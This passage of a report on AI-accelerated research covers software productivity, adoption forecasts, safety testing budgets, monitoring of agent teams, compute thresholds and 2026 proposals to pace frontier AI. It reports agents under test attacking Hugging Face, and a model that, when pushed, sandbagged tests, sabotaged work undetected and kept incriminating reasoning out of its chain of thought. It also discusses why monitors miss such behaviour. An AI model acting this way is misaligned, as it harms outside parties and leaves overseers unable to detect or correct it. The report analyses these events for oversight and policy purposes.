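| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every stage. Some of that is harmless, because AI tools write longer code than people do and a 17-fold increase in lines isn't valuable in itself. But commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. This comparison slightly overstates the drop because the commit figure includes agents that work alone, and the study did not estimate their effect on releases, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Without those agents, commits still rose by 140%.

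Demirer and colleagues explain the loss with a model in which each stage combines AI output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the formula for labour and chips in AI research, this corresponds to ρ = −3, which implies a much tighter limit than the values of −0.5 and −0.2 considered there. If both inputs had equal weight, unlimited AI output would raise the result of a single stage by at most 26%. The limit would be looser if human effort had less weight, and AI can also take over some of the human effort in later stages.

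Demirer and colleagues then looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

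The bottleneck may ease as companies reorganise. Demirer told Eastwood that firms could use smaller teams, move people from writing code to releasing and maintaining it, and let AI handle some of the approval paperwork. The 30% figure therefore comes from companies that had mostly added AI to an old way of working.

### How widely firms use AI

Adoption is uneven even among software firms. He and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which more than 70% of developers said they use AI every day, and by April 2026 the company they studied labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. In the 224 organisations of the *Comprehension Audits* study, only 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI by the end. That figure undercounts AI use because a developer can paste a model's code without leaving a trace, but the gap is still large for a group made up mostly of AI developers.

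The number of people who use AI is a poor guide to its economic effect, because they may use it for only a small share of their work. *AI is Not Normal Technology* discusses figures from August 2024, when about 40% of American adults used generative AI but it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. If AI helps with 3% of working hours and makes that work twice as fast, it saves only 1.5% of all working time. The usage figures are two years old, and agents have since taken on much longer tasks.

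### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei thinks people should ask what the "marginal returns to intelligence" are in each field, meaning how much extra intelligence would help when something else may be scarce. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Research may similarly be limited by a lack of data, the speed at which cells grow, or the need for people's permission. Some systems are also too chaotic for anyone to predict, and more intelligence can't change the laws of physics.

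He nevertheless expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He counts from the point when there are millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. His main argument is that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He believes that talent limits these discoveries more than money or laboratory time does. The same few people often make several of them, on small budgets, and many could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

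The CRISPR example is less convincing than it looks, because we now know which clue mattered. In the 1980s, CRISPR was one of many strange stretches of bacterial DNA. Anthropic's 950 agents recently found another strange stretch in 21 hours, but the company's scientists still need experiments to find out what it does.

The forecast also depends on shorter trials. If drugs still take nine years to reach patients after discovery, only those discovered in the first year of the decade would arrive by its end. On Amodei's one-year path, drugs discovered in any of the first nine years would arrive in time. Someone could therefore accept his forecast for the pace of discovery but, expecting trials to stay slow, still expect few new treatments within ten years.

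Other critics think he is too cautious. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that he seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the best people for five to ten years. Amodei anticipated this in a footnote, where he says AI will probably improve itself but the extra intelligence will matter less and less. That is plausible for work that has to wait for cells to grow, but less plausible for inventing new research tools, where he himself thinks more intelligence would help a great deal.

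### A century of technology in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think it more likely than not that AI will produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Their argument starts from how fast research effort is growing. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while they estimate that AI systems' research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because companies add chips and each chip can do more work.

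They calculate that a century of progress in a decade would need roughly a thousandfold increase in research effort, allowing for ideas becoming harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work. They then multiply this requirement by ten to allow for experiments and equipment. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for the decade after it matches human research effort. The total increase is about ten millionfold, a thousand times more than they think is necessary.

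The extra factor of ten is the weak point because it assumes that enough thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If thinking and experiments are strong complements, as Demirer and colleagues found for AI and human effort in software, no amount of thinking can do this, and a thousandfold surplus of thinking gives nearly the same result as a millionfold surplus.

MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that, with so much thinking available, researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments and studying the results. Researchers could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a century of progress doesn't require every field to advance by a century, since rapid progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for little or none in medicine. This last point supports the forecast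 but makes it less important to the public, because patients gain little from a century of progress in mathematics unless some of it leads to a treatment.

Their strongest answer is that AI could also take over the physical work. Once robots can build factories and more robots, a shortage of human workers would no longer limit how many laboratories and power plants the world can build. In 2025 they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of a very drunk person, though they expected robots to improve quickly and get cheaper. They accept that people would have to help build the first capable robots, so the growth in robot numbers would start gradually. Robots could also run thousands of experiments at once, but they couldn't shorten an experiment that has to wait for a mouse to age.

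### Why adoption might take decades

Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread like earlier technologies. In slides for a talk on their work, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the development of products, their early use and the slow changes organisations make to get the full benefit. One of his examples is the electrification of factories. Owners who merely replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

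This explains the software studies well. The company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to double its output, despite unlimited tools and a clear order from its leaders, and had to rebuild its review process along the way. Kapoor and Narayanan also quote the journalist Derek Thompson, who observed that, as of May 2026, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. In *Could AI slow science?*, they even question the assumption that AI will make science faster, since scientists can already produce more papers without making more progress.

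The main objection is that an AI system may be able to help with its own adoption, unlike earlier technologies such as the electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory. It could write the software that connects it to a company's records, train the staff and prepare the application to a regulator. If it can do everything a remote employee can, a company might adopt it much as it hires a person. New firms built around AI could also take customers from old ones, so adoption wouldn't have to wait for the old ones to change. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also rejects the idea that worries about safety will hold back the use of advanced AI for decades.

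Past forecasts give neither side much reason for confidence. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, credits Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with remarkably accurate predictions in 2021 about what AI would be able to do, but judges his predictions about the effects on society much less favourably. Although the newsletter's editors have their own theory to defend, the contrast makes sense because extending a trend in test scores is easier than predicting what courts, voters and customers will do.

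### When AI takes over the slow steps

The company described by He and colleagues offers some of the best evidence that AI can take over a slow human step. AI review overtook human review there within months of the target, although the company had set no goal for AI review. Managers needed to keep the code moving, and handing the checking to AI was quicker than hiring reviewers. Other organisations with a growing queue will face the same pressure wherever the law doesn't require a person to check.

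But checking is easier to hand over to AI in software, because a company can usually reverse a bad change within minutes. A regulator can't undo the harm from a dangerous drug, and a city can't easily move a badly placed power station. So AI could take over soonest where mistakes are easy to correct. For drugs, a regulator could begin by letting AI check applications for missing data while people still made the decisions. Even if that saved all 1.5 years of the last stage, the three phases of trials would still take 6.5 years at the usual pace.

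## What does it mean for testing and oversight?

A team of agents can finish a project before anybody has read what they wrote. Safety tests can also miss dangerous abilities, because a model that fails a dangerous task with little computation may succeed with more. Most rules for advanced AI depend on how much computation a developer used to train a model, and ignore how much people use to run it.

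### How much should a safety test spend?

Developers and government institutes test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Every test limits the tokens, steps, time or money an agent can use. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the testing company Irregular, reports that these limits rarely mattered until late 2025, because most models soon got stuck. Recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

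In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If a developer had decided to add safeguards once a model's success rate reached 20%, it would wrongly conclude from the smaller test that this model didn't need them.

The token budget also changes how fast time horizons seem to grow. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, horizons double every 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million tokens per task, but every 40 to 50 days with 50 million, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Over six months, a horizon that doubles every 80 days grows almost fivefold, while one that doubles every 45 days grows 16-fold.

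Testing a single agent at the larger budget is affordable. A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in its suite would cost about $3,600. But the agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote 2,600 times as many tokens, which would cost about $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. Running the suite at that scale, with the same number of attempts, would cost about $2.3 billion.

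AISI is therefore trying to use runs with little compute to predict the results of runs with much more. It also wants to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test, beyond which extra tokens don't help a model solve more tasks. Some tests may have no such budget within practical limits. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the performance of seven models on two simulated attacks rose with the logarithm of compute without levelling off.

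Larger budgets may help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared agents on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and BOTS, in which agents investigate an attack that has already happened. Larger budgets raised scores on Cybench but did not meaningfully improve them on BOTS. This is only one benchmark of each kind, but a tester who gives both sides the same small budget could misjudge the balance between them.

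### What testers do now

AISI now tests leading models at several token budgets, with very large ones for the hardest tasks. McFadyen and colleagues want testers to publish the whole curve of score against tokens. Scores at high budgets show what a well-funded group could do with a model, and scores at low budgets show what someone with little money could do.

Developers' reports are less consistent. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic gave results for two hacking benchmarks at two budgets. Opus 5 was close to the stronger Mythos 5 after two hours but had fallen behind after six, so a two-hour test would have missed most of the difference. Published limits can also be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 first listed one test's limit as a million tokens, but a correction six days later changed it to an unlimited budget.

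Tests of whole teams are rarer. When AISI writes about parallel compute, it means separate attempts by single agents. One of Anthropic's system cards reports results for teams, but they are from BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find information online. Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities with 45 cooperating agents comes closer to a safety test of a team. Agensh got more done than single agents in the same time when rebuilding software. If other teams do too, a developer that tests only single agents may underestimate what customers can do with a thousand agents working together.

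### Hours to act, days to notice

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. These dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and press coverage in Fortune. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* reports that roughly 1,200 agents were involved and about 700 eventually joined the attack.

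OpenAI discovered the attack nine days after it started, enough time for two consecutive runs like the one on Navier–Stokes. A manager who reviews such work once a week would usually see only the finished result.

A company can make agents stop and wait for approval, but the delay depends on how quickly somebody answers. If an 88-hour run stops ten times and each review takes an hour, it lasts 98 hours. If each review waits 16 hours for the next working day, the run lasts 248 hours, nearly three times as long as it would without stops. Companies that want both speed and human approval therefore need reviewers on duty day and night.

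Governments react more slowly still. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

### Who reads millions of messages?

The agents in the Hugging Face incident posted more than 70,000 messages. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 15 working weeks to read them. The 2.7 million messages of the Navier–Stokes team would take 11 years. OpenAI would have needed about 74,000 people, reading around the clock at 250 words a minute, to read everything those agents wrote as they wrote it.

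Reading a random sample works only if the problem appears in many messages. If people read 1% of the 2.7 million messages and a harmful plan takes up 50 of them, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. The reader would also have to recognise that message as part of a harmful plan, and one message from a plan shared among many agents may look harmless.

Models can read messages fast enough to keep up with the run. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that models monitor all outside customers' work in which GPT-6 Astra uses tools, at "significant compute cost", and that OpenAI runs a similar system internally. Even a monitor that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the Navier–Stokes messages would raise only 2,700 false alarms. If each took five minutes to check, three people working around the clock could check them all during the run.

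Missed warnings are harder to deal with than false alarms. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. These results come mostly from tests in which people told the model to avoid detection. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra conceals its reasoning in a secret code.

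In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal OpenAI programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Fewer flags could mean that the model behaves better or that the monitor catches less. OpenAI's other alignment tests suggest better behaviour, but they are also less reliable if a model can hide what it is doing.

*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* predicted in 2025 that longer chains of thought would make models easier to supervise, as long as the reasoning stayed in ordinary language. Astra's results suggest that readable reasoning isn't enough. A monitor may have to judge agents more by what they do, such as which files they change, and block risky actions.

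### Who can afford the results?

Few people can pay millions of dollars for one result. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, recalls Andy Warhol's remark that the president and the bum on the corner drink the same Coca-Cola. AI was similar when a dollar a day bought everyone the same assistant. Ord argues that this equality ends when users can pay for more thinking, and notes that OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for its highest level.

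The high price also helps safety. If a new model needs 100 times the inference to reach a given ability, its developer can run only a hundredth as many copies on the day it is ready. Ord told the 80,000 Hours podcast that an AI able to do human-level work for $10,000 an hour might change little at first, whereas one that cost ten cents an hour would change a great deal. Researchers and governments could study the expensive system before it became cheap. The *Implications* post adds that terrorists who stole such a model could hardly afford to run it, though a state with enough chips could.

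This protection lasts only until prices fall. If inference gets ten times cheaper every year, as that post estimated, a $6.5 million result costs $65,000 after two years and $6,500 after three.

A developer may also be able to take an ability that needs a lot of computation at inference and train it into a model that needs less. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its designers used a long search to improve its moves, trained the network to predict the improved moves without the search, and repeated the process. The finished program was rated 5,185 with search, well above any human, and 3,055 without it, about the level of a professional player.

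Ord doesn't know whether this would work as well for language models. If it does, a company could make its internal models far more capable while outsiders judged its progress by older public ones. So he favours requiring companies to disclose what their best models can do.

### Do limits on training compute still work?

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Ord argues that such thresholds lose some of their hold when people can buy ability at inference instead. His rule of thumb is

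effective training compute = training compute × (increase in inference)^0.7

A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference performs like one trained with about 10^27, which is far above the EU threshold. Its own training compute is still below the threshold.

Ord admits that many methods stop improving well before a 10,000-fold increase. Brown thinks the model mattered far more than the team for the Navier–Stokes proof, which also suggests that training still matters a lot. Regulators can therefore still use thresholds to pick out the models that need closer attention, but being below the threshold doesn't show that a model is safe at every inference budget. Adding inference to the threshold is difficult because regulators would have to know how each customer uses a model. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports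 that Anthropic's 2026 regulatory proposal keeps the 10^25 threshold and combines it with a test based partly on revenue.

The main reply to Ord is that heavy inference needs a lot of chips, and whoever owns the chips can measure their use or switch them off. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. Cloud companies could check who their customers are, keep records and cut off dangerous users. But Ansari judged none of the methods adequate against a capable state that runs its own models. The methods also give little control over people who run open models on their own machines, and monitoring every request raises privacy problems.

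A single large project may also be less visible than the reply assumes. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 410,000 tokens per second on average. At the speeds measured for DeepSeek models on Nvidia's recent chips, that would take from about 80 chips with short contexts to 1,800 with long ones. OpenAI's model may need several times more, but even 10,000 chips would fill only part of a large data centre. Ord adds that inference is easier to spread over many sites than training. An inspector looking for huge buildings and power lines would probably miss such a project, though a cloud company could notice it in its accounts.

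Automating a whole laboratory's research is easier to detect because it uses a large share of the company's chips for months. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* requiring companies to report regularly how they use their chips, have independent auditors check the reports, and limit the share used to make models more capable. In their example, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they think is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover.

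### Proposals to slow automated research

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, but didn't ask for an immediate halt.

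Amodei then argued in a 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI was advancing faster than the safeguards. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed the call, while policymakers' reactions were mixed.

The proposals became more specific in November. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* describes a plan by Jakub Pachocki under which companies would agree not to pass certain limits until they could better understand and monitor their models. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which OpenAI has also suggested for tracking progress. Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be. A limit on perplexity alone would have the same gap as a limit on training compute, because a company could stay within either limit and still run more agents for longer.

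On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller research projects continue. At the pace Christiano considers possible, six weeks would bring more than a year of ordinary progress. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

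Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the five principles that Amodei wants in US law: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. On the speed limit, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that Anthropic already keeps each new model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, with the option of an extension.

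A waiting period adds to training time. For a laboratory that finishes a model every three months, waiting 14 days after each one cuts its output from four models a year to about 3.5, and waiting 90 days cuts it to two. The effect would be smaller if older models could do most of the research in the meantime, or if each new model were a bigger improvement.

### Objections to a slowdown

The US administration is the largest obstacle in the short term. President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development, and the Associated Press reported that he vowed in September never to "stifle" AI. The Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections could increase pressure in Congress for safety rules, but could also lead to a clash with the president.

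Some critics doubt the companies' motives. When Anthropic called earlier in 2026 for a way to coordinate a worldwide slowdown, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of intent than an essay, because the company gives something up by delaying. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that rules only large laboratories can afford to follow would protect those laboratories from competitors. He also says that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would hold the off switch. But any company can ignore voluntary limits. Google has released four versions of Gemini 4 since mid-October.

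ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that limits on compute or automated research would cost the United States part of its lead over China but probably not all of it, though many fear that China would overtake it. The article estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies developed new models more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down too. The estimate depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying, which is hard to measure from outside.
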